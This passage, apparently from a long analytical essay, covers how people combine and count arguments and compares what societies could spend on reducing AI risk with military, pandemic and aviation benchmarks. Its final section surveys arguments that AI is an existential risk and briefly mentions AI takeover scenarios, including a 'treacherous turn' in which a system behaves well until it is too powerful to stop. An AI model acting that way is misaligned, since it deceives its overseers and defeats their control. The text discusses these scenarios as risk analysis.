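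Tallying needs little data because it only requires knowing which way each attribute points. Suppose an attribute favours the right object 70% of the time. Someone who guesses its direction from one past comparison has a 70% chance of guessing correctly, so they will decide the next comparison correctly 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). With three past comparisons the figure rises to 61%, and it can never exceed 70%.

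Other large tests had similar results. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) found that simple rules were only a few percentage points behind the best algorithm on average across 56 data sets. In *Simple Regression Models* (2017), which used 60 data sets, equal weights and similar methods routinely beat the most advanced ones, especially on small samples, but no simple method predicted well everywhere. A blog post that borrows Dawes's title, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, reports that equal weights reduced the error of nine established models for forecasting American elections by 4% on average over ten elections. The gain was small, but it required no fitting.

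Counting arguments can also work. Fox and Krause (1991), in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, describe a medical program that used rules such as "an elderly patient with weight loss may have cancer" instead of probabilities. It chose the diagnosis with the highest ratio of arguments for to arguments against. On some 400 patients, each with one of five stomach and bowel conditions, it was right about 70% of the time. A program that calculated probabilities did about equally well but used twice as much information about symptoms.

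Fox and Krause also cite a comparison in which a non-numerical program differed from a probabilistic one only on diagnoses with a prior probability of 3% or less. One would expect counting to go wrong there, because a rare disease needs much stronger evidence than a common one, yet three arguments count the same for either. Someone who starts out thinking that a catastrophe from AI is very unlikely has the same problem, because they cannot work out from a count of arguments how much to change their estimate.

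All these tests had known outcomes to check against, such as the students' grades and the patients' diagnoses. Dawes had heard the objection that such outcomes are short-term and trivial. He replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody had given a reason to think human judgement would lose less accuracy than a formula over longer periods. He was willing to use equal weights even for an outcome that nobody can measure, such as how fulfilled a student will be in their profession, if people know which considerations matter and whether each one counts for or against.

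That is a good defence of formulas against intuition, but formulas and intuition could both predict badly. The condition about direction is also hard to meet when comparing causes. Lee and his critics disagree about whether more safety spending would reduce AI risk or increase it, and a random or equal weight with the wrong sign makes a formula worse. A funder who is confident about the directions could reasonably use equal weights as a check on intuition, but the experiments give no estimate of how accurate the resulting ranking would be.

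### Choosing by the number of criteria

People who have to choose by several criteria do sometimes count them. Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, a mathematician, tested this on 62 college students, who chose between imaginary marriage partners two at a time:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
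| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Counting criteria produces a cycle here, as it did with AI risk, malaria and pandemics. Seventeen students showed this cycle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

Seventeen out of 62 is 27%, and students who tossed a coin for each pair would have produced cycles 25% of the time, so the number of cycles is poor evidence that anyone was counting. The direction of the cycles is much better evidence, because coin tosses would produce cycles in both directions equally often. The chance that all 17 would run in the predicted direction is about one in 131,000.

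Bar-Hillel and Margalit's *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988) reports that the other 45 students ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them by intelligence alone. So most students did not count criteria, at least in this informal experiment, where nothing depended on their answers. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that people are more inclined to trade criteria off against each other once they notice that their choices form a cycle.

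Bar-Hillel and Margalit also warn that requiring a bigger majority does not prevent cycles. With twelve options and twelve criteria, even a rule that requires a lead on eleven criteria can produce one. Another risky rule, which they take from the psychologist Amos Tversky, treats small differences as ties. Suppose an employer prefers the more intelligent applicant but ignores gaps of less than three IQ points and then goes by experience. An applicant with an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience beats one with 117 and three years, who beats one with 119 and none. But the third applicant beats the first, because their IQs differ by four points. A funder who ignores small differences in estimated cost-effectiveness, and then goes by the quality of the evidence, could also end up with preferences that form a cycle.

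### How readers combine strong and weak arguments

Suppose a reader would rate one argument 8 out of 10 for strength and three others 2 each. The four together will seem more convincing than the first alone if the reader adds the ratings, which gives 14, but less convincing if the reader averages them, which gives 3.5.

In *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), Obermaier and Koch looked for both patterns in four online experiments, with 566 participants in the analysis. Each participant read a short text in favour of a project, such as a politician's post about renovating a cultural centre. Some texts gave one strong argument, and others put three or four weaker arguments before it. Participants then rated the project on five scales, such as "bad" to "good", which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 5.

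| Project | Strong argument alone | With weaker ones added | Strength of the weaker ones (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre | 3.88 | 4.22 | 3.1–3.3 |
| Railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | 2.5–3.2 |
| Swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | 2.1–2.4 |
| Health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Health check | 3.56 | 4.07 | 3.2–3.5 |

The two health check rows come from one experiment and show the contrast most clearly. The strong argument was that a check-up can detect heart disease early. Support rose when the text also mentioned dietary advice, emotional stress and savings for the health system. It fell when the added points were instead a free video about cholesterol, a glimpse of everyday life in a hospital and a break from routine. The changes in the table are modest, all between a third and slightly over half of a standard deviation.

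Individually, the falls are not strong evidence. Obermaier and Koch used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the expected direction. On the published figures, a two-tailed test of the railway result gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The swimming pool and health check results would still be significant, but only just. All three falls together are much harder to attribute to chance, and the researchers had predicted the last two.

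Neither simple adding nor simple averaging explains the whole table, because adding positive numbers can't lower a total and averaging in a weaker argument can't raise a mean. Readers may also be including their own starting view in the average. A sceptic might start at 0 and give that view as much weight as one argument. The strong argument alone would bring this person to (0 + 8) ÷ 2 = 4. Adding three arguments of strength 2 would lower the result to 14 ÷ 5 = 2.8, but adding three of strength 5 would raise it to 23 ÷ 5 = 4.6. Obermaier and Koch did not investigate what participants were thinking, so this is only one explanation that fits.

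Obermaier and Koch also chose local, unfamiliar topics so that few participants would already hold a view. They suggest that people who care about an issue might find the same weak arguments stronger. Many readers do have views on AI risk.

### The number of arguments

Rhia Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!* (2023) describes an older experiment in which undergraduates read an editorial giving either three or nine arguments for a campus policy. Those with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Those with more at stake read more carefully, and found nine arguments more persuasive than three if the arguments were strong but less persuasive if they were weak.

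This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 study, where weak arguments did harm even though the participants had little at stake. A difference in design may explain this. The undergraduates saw arguments that were all strong or all weak, so someone reading quickly could be impressed by the length of the list. In the 2024 study, participants could see a good argument and a trivial one side by side.

Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala then studied what people infer about someone who gives many arguments. In their first experiment, 369 people saw an endorsement of an iced coffee brand that gave either three or nine reasons. Nine reasons made the endorser seem more expert but also more biased. Opinions of the coffee were slightly better with nine, and interest in trying it was the same. In the second, 374 people read either one positive review of a restaurant or ten by the same person.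 Ten reviews again made the reviewer seem both more expert and more biased, and made no difference to opinions of the restaurant.

A third experiment, with 969 people, varied the number of reviews from one to ten. Most participants (84%) expected a reviewer to post only one, and perceived bias was already higher with two. Catapano concludes that suspicion begins when someone gives more arguments than is normal in that setting. Ten arguments in a policy report are much less unusual than ten reviews of the same restaurant by one customer, so it could take many more arguments to arouse suspicion in a report. The experimenters varied only the number of arguments, and inferred from statistical associations that perceived expertise helped and perceived bias hurt. Varying those perceptions directly would have given stronger evidence.

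### Whether the weakest argument sinks the case

Some people who argue about AI risk online suspect that audiences judge a set of arguments by its average quality, or even by its weakest argument. If they are right, every poor argument for taking AI risk seriously makes the good ones less persuasive, and a movement with many enthusiastic supporters can look less reasonable than its opponents. One participant, who expects advanced AI to arrive soon, described listing reasons for that forecast from most to least important. Listeners tended to challenge the first reason they doubted and, if the answer did not satisfy them, reject the whole list. This person often felt that giving only the two best reasons would have been more persuasive.

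Others explained the same conversations differently. One suggested that people reply to the doubtful item because saying "I agree with the rest" seems to add nothing, so their objections are a poor guide to their overall view. The forecaster accepted that this was sometimes true but thought some listeners' final opinions did look like averages. Another proposed that people add up arguments but stop listening once the case seems too implausible. Someone else pointed out that a movement's opponents will quote its most objectionable claim whatever its supporters emphasise.

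The 2024 experiments count against the idea that only the weakest argument matters. Readers who saw only the weak arguments for the railway rated it 2.70, and those who also saw the strong one rated it 3.47. If only the weakest argument mattered, adding the strong one would have made no difference. The idea that people stop listening is harder to rule out, because Obermaier and Koch always put the weak arguments first, and some readers may have lost interest before they reached the strong one. Putting the strong argument first would test this. The weak arguments should then lower ratings only a little if readers stop listening, but as much as before if readers average the arguments.

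These results still suggest that an advocate should leave out arguments the intended readers would find clearly weak and keep those they would find moderately good. People who already accept a conclusion may overrate the arguments for it, so the advocate should ask a few intended readers to rate the arguments beforehand, as Obermaier and Koch did for two of their experiments.

This advice has no bearing on whether the claim is true. An independent argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises the odds by a fifth, even if printing it in a leaflet makes the leaflet less persuasive. A funder deciding what to believe should therefore count it, along with the arguments on the other side. Readers who become less confident because they average the arguments are making a mistake, but others may have a good reason to become less confident. If an advocate with every incentive to offer good arguments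 adds trivial ones, readers can reasonably suspect that the advocate had nothing better. An advocate who has read the research will leave the trivial ones out, and readers will lose that clue.

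## Comparing the cost of reducing AI risk with what societies already pay

Funders can find an argument persuasive and still not know what their money would achieve. Several writers have tried to address this by comparing AI risk with costs and dangers that societies already deal with. Each comparison amounts to a claim that one quantity is larger than another, and depends on at least one premise that is easy to miss.

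### Covid-19 and the price of a life

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with the pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their economic activity, and the disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. The inequality is

value of reducing AI risk ≥ value of the protection against Covid-19 ≥ 4% of GDP.

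The left-hand step assumes that money can reduce AI risk as effectively as staying at home reduced infection. The right-hand step assumes that the protection was worth its cost. Jones writes that the comparison has many limitations, that the pandemic was relatively short, and that there is little sense that 4% was the best amount to spend.

The 0.3% is also the wrong number for this purpose because it counts people who died despite the precautions, not the deaths the precautions prevented. The number of deaths prevented could have been much larger or smaller, so the two percentages do not give a cost per unit of risk reduced.

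Jones's other starting point avoids the pandemic. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, which makes removing a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over twenty years it comes to $5,000 a year, or 6% of GDP. But this is a ceiling, because it assumes that the money removes the whole risk. For any smaller reduction, the test is

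cost per person < reduction in risk × $10 million.

For example, an extra $10 billion is about $30 per American. It passes the test if it lowers everyone's risk of death by three in a million, say from 1% to 0.9997%.

To estimate the best amount to spend, Jones built a model in which spending reduces the risk with diminishing returns. The baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives in ten years and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Under these assumptions, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0 and 2% and wide ranges for the other inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the simulations it was at least 1% of GDP, which is more than $310 billion a year according to Gilson (2026).

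In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount was zero. This happens when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. For example, the best amount falls to zero if the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the spending is a fifth as effective. Fewer than 2% of the simulations gave an answer between zero and 1% of GDP, so the best amount was almost always either zero or very large.

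The large spending estimates conflict with the simpler test of whether the reduction in risk is worth its cost. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person but costs $85,000. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cut the risk to 0.67%, which is worth $33,000 a person, but would cost about $134,000 a person even without economic growth.

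The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model includes the cost to people of only one year's spending, although the spending lasts ten years, so it understates the cost tenfold. If we count all ten years, a risk has to be ten times as large to justify the same budget. A 1% risk then justifies no spending, which is Jones's answer for 0.1%, and a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP, which is his answer for 0.5%. The 5% figure is the lower of two medians that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, so it is not an extreme assumption.

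The baseline also relies on a guess about effectiveness, which is pessimistic for small sums. It implies that $10 billion would lower the risk by about one in a million, a third of what the test requires. Nobody has measured the true figure. In slides from August 2025, Jones concluded more modestly that it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP. That amount passes the test if each year's spending reduces a 1% risk by about 1/340 of its size.

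### A share of a much richer future

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what fraction of its consumption humanity should give up, every year for ever, to be certain that AI will not destroy it. In their low-risk case, AI has taken over the main decisions in the economy. There is a 1% chance that it kills everyone at once, and a 1% chance that an AI which starts out safe does so fifty years later. The inequality is

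value of removing a 2% risk of extinction ≥ 10% of consumption a year.

The share of consumption people would give up ranges from 12% to 98%, depending on how fast AI makes the economy grow and how heavily people discount the future. It is 25% with growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%. Growiec and Prettner regard these figures as conservative because they assume less risk aversion than most empirical studies find. With greater risk aversion, people would give up almost all their consumption.

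They link this case to Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the risk of extinction below 0.01%. But the 2% is the risk if a takeover happens, and their own illustration of LeCun's view gives a takeover only a 0.5% chance. Someone who shared that view would have no reason to give up 10% of consumption today.

The people making the payments are also much richer than people today. If consumption grows by 30% a year, giving up a quarter of it sets them back by about a year of growth. The payments also remove the risk completely, which no one can currently buy.

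The model also makes a less visible assumption about the value of being alive, which depends on how far people's consumption exceeds the level at which they would die. The published results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level, as if someone living on $47,000 a year could survive on $1. If the ratio were 47, the lowest figure would fall from 12% to 5%, and the 25% figure would fall to 18%. These shares are still large, so they support the general point that rich people should pay a lot to remove even a small risk of extinction, but that point isn't enough to work out how much a government should add to this year's budget.

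### The military comparison with current figures

Lee's ratio of 8,000 comes from an $800 billion military budget and $0.1 billion of spending on AI safety. Dividing the assumed military risk of 8% by 8,000 gives the 0.001% in the inequality:

AI risk according to forecasters (2.1% or more) > AI risk implied by the budgets (0.001%).

Both budgets have changed. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks arms spending, puts American military expenditure at $954 billion in 2025 (SIPRI 2026). Mondaq's *Defense Funding Update* gives roughly $1 trillion for fiscal 2026. The grants listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. These totals are nearly all philanthropic and leave out what AI companies and governments spend, so the true ratios are lower than the middle rows of this table suggest.

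| Military spending | AI safety spending | Ratio | Implied AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 billion (Lee) | $0.1 billion | 8,000 | 0.001% |
| $954 billion (2025) | $0.55 billion | 1,700 | 0.005% |
| $1 trillion (2026) | $1.8 billion | 560 | 0.014% |
| $1 trillion (2026) | $10 million, one federal centre | 100,000 | 0.00008% |

The last row corrects a mismatch in the letter, which addresses policymakers but compares one government's military budget with the whole world's safety funding. The closest federal equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, which received $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop. Not all of that money is for safety. *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, proposes raising the centre's budget to $28 million to speed up innovation and the adoption of American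 AI.

Lee's forecasts come from a 2022 tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 2.1% among superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, and 12% among AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions and found the two groups about equally accurate, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer either estimate. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, of which AI contributed about 3 percentage points.

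With the 2026 budgets, forecasters' estimates are still at least 150 times the implied risk. Lee gives no source for the 8%, but no possible figure would make the budgets consistent with a 2.1% risk from AI, because the military risk would have to be more than 1,000%. Someone defending both budgets has to argue that military spending has other benefits, such as preventing smaller wars, or that a dollar of it does more to reduce risk.

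### Risks that other fields refuse to run

Price (2024) compares levels of risk rather than budgets in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. His principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this principle when they treat many people with chest pain as possible heart attack patients, knowing that most aren't having a heart attack.

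Price's main benchmark is commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one accident in 10 million flights. He suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species:

AI risk > 1 in 10 million.

Nearly everyone who has published an estimate accepts this inequality. Even 0.01%, the ceiling on LeCun's estimate, is a thousand times greater. Price can therefore answer the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that a principle like his would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. He replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

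The benchmark is less reliable. One in 10 million is the risk of a single flight, and Price does not specify whether the AI figure should apply to a year, a new system or the whole development of the technology. The accident rate also shows how safe airlines have become, which may not be the highest risk people would accept. Passengers might accept a higher risk if safety cost more.

His other example, the space shuttle Challenger, shows that an organisation's official standard can differ from what it does. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. In 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals warned that it was too cold to launch. NASA officials objected to the warning, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The launch went ahead, and all seven crew members died.

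Price's argument is a good answer to someone who dismisses AI risk as too improbable to discuss, as he accuses the journal *Nature* of doing. But it leaves out costs, so it cannot show that any particular spending is worthwhile.

### What the next dollar would do

Two equal risks do not justify equal budgets unless money works equally well against both. Economists measure this with an *elasticity*, here the percentage by which a risk falls when spending on it rises by 1%. The effect of the next dollar is

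elasticity × size of the risk ÷ current spending.

Suppose two risks are both 2% and have the same elasticity, but one has a budget of $1 billion and the other $500 billion. An extra dollar does 500 times as much good in the smaller budget. This advantage disappears if the elasticity is 500 times lower for the risk with the smaller budget. Lee's argument requires roughly equal elasticities, and his commenters doubted that anyone knew what to spend the money on.

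Lee answered with the analogy of a country whose enemies had developed drone swarms that could destroy all its tanks and ships. Even if every proposed defence had failed, its government would pay people to look for one rather than cut the military budget to almost nothing. A commenter replied that none of this amounts to a budget, writing that "concrete plans translate into a budget." Lee then offered some possibilities, including better security at AI companies, research grants, and a reserve fund to compensate workers and businesses if AI systems had to be shut down suddenly.

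His more general reply, that a 50% chance of success only halves the expected effect, is sound but limited. With the 2026 budgets, a 2.1% risk from AI and Lee's 8% military risk, equal elasticities would make the next safety dollar about 150 times as effective as the next military one. The safety dollar would still have the larger expected effect if safety spending had only a 1% chance of matching the elasticity of military spending and otherwise did nothing.

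But how large the budget should be depends heavily on the chance of success. As spending on safety grows, each further dollar does less. On Lee's assumptions, the two kinds of spending become equally effective when the safety budget reaches about $260 billion. A 50% chance of working reduces that to $130 billion, and a 1% chance reduces it to $2.6 billion, not far above what funders expect to give in 2026. Lee's reply is therefore a reason to spend more than now, but it doesn't settle whether to add a few hundred million dollars or a hundred billion.

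The reply also leaves out the possibility that the money does harm. If safety spending is as likely to speed up dangerous AI as to make AI safer, and the harm would equal the benefit, its expected effect is zero. Lee's defence, that an equal sum added to both sides would still favour safety, has weakened as the safety budget has grown. An extra $1 billion would have multiplied the budget in his letter at least sixfold, but would raise the 2026 figure by just over half.

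### When the comparator is bad value

Spending on AI risk can also look good because it is being compared with wasteful spending. The classic evidence on how much value for money varies is *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), which collected published cost estimates for 587 ways of saving lives in the United States and adjusted them, where possible, to a common method. The measures ranged from some that saved more money than they cost to others that cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved.

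| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved (1993 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Medical treatment and prevention | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

Because cost-effectiveness varies so widely, an advocate can nearly always find something society pays for that does less good per dollar. Showing that reducing AI risk does more good per dollar than one of the most expensive toxin controls on the list would therefore prove very little. A funder would learn more from comparing it with the best measures that still lack money.

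The $10 million value of a life is a better benchmark than any single programme because agencies apply it to many decisions, but it is still generous. If an average American has forty years left, it amounts to $250,000 per year of life. The median measure in the 1995 study cost $42,000 per year of life, or somewhat over $90,000 in today's money. A programme against AI risk could therefore pass the official test, and so be worth buying, without being the best use of the money, because it could still cost more than twice as much per year of life as the median measure.

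Military spending is a particularly unstable benchmark. The White House asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, an increase of 44%, and a Senate committee responded with a bill for nearly $1.1 trillion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If Congress granted the full request and the military risk had not risen, Lee's rule would call for 44% more spending on AI safety, even though nothing about AI had changed. One of Lee's commenters noted that military budgets also reward constituents and make politicians look good, so they are poor evidence of how much risk people think the money removes.

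### The benefits lost by slowing AI

A research grant requires little besides money, but a policy that slows AI down also means going without what AI would have provided in the meantime, such as cures or higher incomes. Jones's spending model leaves out this loss because it takes the development of AI as given and calculates only how much to spend on protection. Lee admits that it is far easier to make a numerical case for more safety funding than for regulation. His and Jones's figures therefore cannot be applied directly to the 2026 proposals to pace the development of the most advanced AI.

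Jones examined the lost benefits in an earlier paper, which his slides summarise. Suppose AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but also carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. People with a low aversion to risk should accept a risk of up to 33%. More cautious people should accept 2% or less, because extra consumption adds little to lives that are already comfortable. But if AI would also halve death rates, even very cautious people should accept about 25%, because dying of cancer is as bad for them as dying because of AI.

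Growiec and Prettner find an even sharper contrast. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, society should accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction if its risk aversion is 1 on the standard scale, but only 0.28% if it is 1.5. A modest disagreement about risk aversion is enough to reverse a decision about whether to build the technology.

About 60 million of the world's more than 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, delaying it by a year would result in about 30 million more deaths, nearly 0.4% of the people now alive. The delay would save more of them than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. For a three-month delay, the threshold is about 0.1 points. Counting future generations or giving less weight to deaths in old age would lower these thresholds. If AI would do little for health, even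 a very small reduction in risk would save more lives than the delay lost.

Lost income can matter as much. If AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%, delaying it by a year leaves people about 25% poorer at every later date than they would have been. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people should pay about the same share to remove the whole 2% risk, so a year's delay would have to remove nearly all of it to be worthwhile. If growth rises to only 5%, the delay costs about 3% of consumption and would need to remove only about a fifth of the risk. People who expect large economic benefits from AI therefore have more reason to object to a delay, and they should want to know what safety work it would make possible.

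### Four reasons or one

| Comparison | Size of AI risk | Value of survival | Effect of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 1% in the baseline | $10 million a life | Assumed, with a wide range |
| Growiec and Prettner | About 2% after a takeover | Derived from consumption | Assumed to remove the whole risk |
| Lee | 2.1% or more | Cancels out | Assumed to match military spending |
| Price | Above 1 in 10 million | Not needed | Not considered |

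The most obvious overlap is in the first column. Jones and Lee both cite surveys of AI researchers from the same series, with medians of 5% or 10% depending on the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the latest survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction. If the wording raised the answers, it weakened both comparisons. Lee can still rely on the tournament, and Jones's baseline uses a risk well below the survey medians, although once the units are corrected, the risk would have to be above about 2% to justify any spending in that baseline.

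Valuing survival is a smaller problem. Jones uses the official value of a life, and Growiec and Prettner calculate a value from people's consumption, so an error in one need not affect the other. Lee does not need to value survival, because he measures both risks in terms of the same kind of catastrophe. This is an advantage of his method, and it resembles Christiano's advice to compare two options directly so that shared uncertainties cancel.

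None of the four arguments includes evidence about what an additional dollar would achieve. Three rely on an assumption about this, and Price's does not need one because he makes no claim about spending. His argument is the most independent, and it supports the weakest conclusion, that the risk deserves attention.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 40% chance that extra money would do almost nothing to reduce AI risk. The other three comparisons would all fail if that were true, so the chance that they all fail for this reason is 40%. Treating them as independent would give 6%, which is too low. Adding a comparison with the budget for flood defences or road safety would leave that chance at 40%. Evidence that a particular safety programme had made AI systems less dangerous, and at what cost, could lower it.

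## Surveys of the arguments for AI risk and how far they are independent

The comparisons with Covid-19, armies and airliners all depend on an estimate of AI risk, which people tend to defend with several arguments. The more of those arguments share a premise, the more an objection to that premise weakens the case for the estimate.

### Ten arguments and their shared premises

In August 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. They set out most of the arguments as a few numbered premises with some counterarguments. The premises of the first argument are that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, that people will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will be competent enough to achieve them. The conclusion is that AI systems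 will control most of the future and direct it against human interests.

The table summarises all ten and marks where three premises recur.

| Argument | In brief | AI has its own goals | AI outperforms people | Change is very fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems with bad goals get their way | Yes | Yes | |
| Second species | Humans dominate animals through superior abilities, and AI will surpass ours | Implied | Yes | |
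| Loss of control via inferiority | People hand most decisions to AI because it decides better | | Yes | |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to steer them | | | Yes |
| Human non-alignment | AI lets some people build a future that others would find catastrophic | | | |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up other dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands | | | Partly |
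| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how these systems work, so they may do great unintended harm | | | |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition, which can lead to results nobody wants | | | |
| Large impacts | AI will change society greatly, and large changes carry large risks | | | |
| Expert opinion | The median expert or forecaster often puts the risk at 0.4% to 5% | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |

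Grace and Young warn that the arguments often concern the same scenarios or use the same evidence. All ten also depend on AI becoming very powerful, though the last, which appeals to expert opinion, does so through the experts' reasoning.

The number of arguments depends on how one divides them. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* counted at least six in 2019. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, a draft from June 2024, has eleven. The draft leaves out expert opinion, but has separate entries for small groups with destructive technology, lone actors who no longer need many helpers, and accidents with powerful technology. The August list covers most of these three in one entry, "Catastrophic tools". The evidence had hardly changed in two months, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much evidence there is.

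An invented example shows what happens when a shared premise fails. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that advanced AI systems will have goals of their own and, if they do, a 10% chance that they cause a catastrophe, which gives a 4% risk. The reader adds 2% for weapons that people develop with AI and 1% for destructive competition between people who use it, for a total of about 7%. The total falls to about 3% if AI systems turn out not to have goals of their own and rises to about 13% if they do.

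The second species argument involves much the same takeover as the first argument, so a reader who added another 4% for it, making 11% in total, would count one scenario twice.

### How persuasive people found them

The August list came with polls on whether readers found each argument compelling. Expert opinion came last in one forum's poll, which surprised a reader who thought it was an obviously good argument. Others replied that it is useful mainly to people who don't know the subject, and that the experts had their own reasons for worrying. If those reasons are the other nine arguments, including expert opinion counts them twice.

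One reader wanted to ask people, for each argument, what probability of catastrophe they would give if they had seen only that argument. The reader avoided asking for likelihood ratios because they would not be conditionally independent. But these probabilities would also be hard to interpret, because an answer of 10% shows that the argument was persuasive only if the person started below 10%.

Grace and Young (2024) also tested the arguments on the American public, in four rounds of a "small and scrappy" poll reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* They did not carefully analyse the results or check them for errors, and found them very confusing. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, gives a sample of about 570. When participants also saw counterarguments, more of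 them lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it. Without counterarguments, slightly more raised it than lowered it, and the average rise was 1.3%. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so such a small average rise is weak evidence that the arguments persuaded people.

Even a small effect could matter if the arguments were independent. Suppose one argument justified raising an estimate of the risk by 1.3 percentage points, from 10% to 11.3%. Its likelihood ratio would be about 1.15. Ten independent arguments of that strength would raise the estimate to about 30%, while ten versions of the same argument would leave it at 11.3%.

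### How the case changed after *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which shaped the early debate, identified alignment as the main problem and concluded that a catastrophe was likely. Its argument relied on the assumption that superintelligent AI would arrive in a sudden jump. Without the jump, it is much less clear that one system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or that trial and error would fail to solve alignment. The same assumption supported the fear of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

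Paul Christiano and Katja Grace still based their arguments on the alignment problem but did not assume a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They argued that human values could gradually lose their influence if AI systems spread through the economy before anyone has solved alignment. They seem to have left open whether that would be an existential catastrophe. Other writers warned of misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. These dangers require neither a sudden jump nor unsolved alignment, but they are rarely existential in scale. Early versions of the newer arguments also tended to be less detailed than Bostrom's.

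Sympathetic readers will see this as progress, since an argument that works with or without a sudden jump needs one premise fewer, and dangers such as misuse could arise even if someone solved alignment. Others will suspect that people lost their main argument, kept their conclusion and looked for new arguments to support it.

The odds rule gives a way to tell these apart. Suppose someone relied on an argument with a likelihood ratio of 4, gave it up, and found two independent arguments with ratios of 1.5 each. The new arguments have a combined ratio of 2.25, so this person should be less confident than before, despite having more arguments. If their confidence stayed the same, they either had other evidence or had settled on the conclusion in advance.

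Some evidence supports each reading. One reader of the ten arguments was worried about AI, thought none of the ten explained why very well, and concluded that the search for arguments wasn't finished. This reader seems to have reached the conclusion before finding a reason for it, although people can also have good reasons that a list leaves out. Most of the newer arguments, however, reach weaker conclusions than Bostrom's, so they would have been of little use to someone determined to defend his.

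The people who changed the argument may also be different from those who first believed it. For eight of the ten arguments, Grace and Young name people who have discussed the argument favourably. Five people account for 12 of the 20 mentions, but the three named under "catastrophic tools" (Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Yoshua Bengio) appear under no other argument. A movement can therefore change its arguments without any member changing theirs. Finding out whether individuals changed their arguments would require their estimates of the risk before and after they gave up the idea of a sudden jump.

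*Against AI as an existential risk* is an attempt to compile the best sceptical arguments, including the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts and the unreliability of long arguments. A commenter objected that collecting every argument for one side of a controversy leads people to include weak ones, and preferred to collect the best models of the subject. The objection applies equally to the ten arguments for concern, although Grace and Young did include counterarguments.

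### Where the two sides part

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series that often covers AI. For each opinion, language models extracted the conclusion and the chain of premises behind it, and filled in unstated premises. Two models worked separately on most steps, and a third compared their results and produced a final version.

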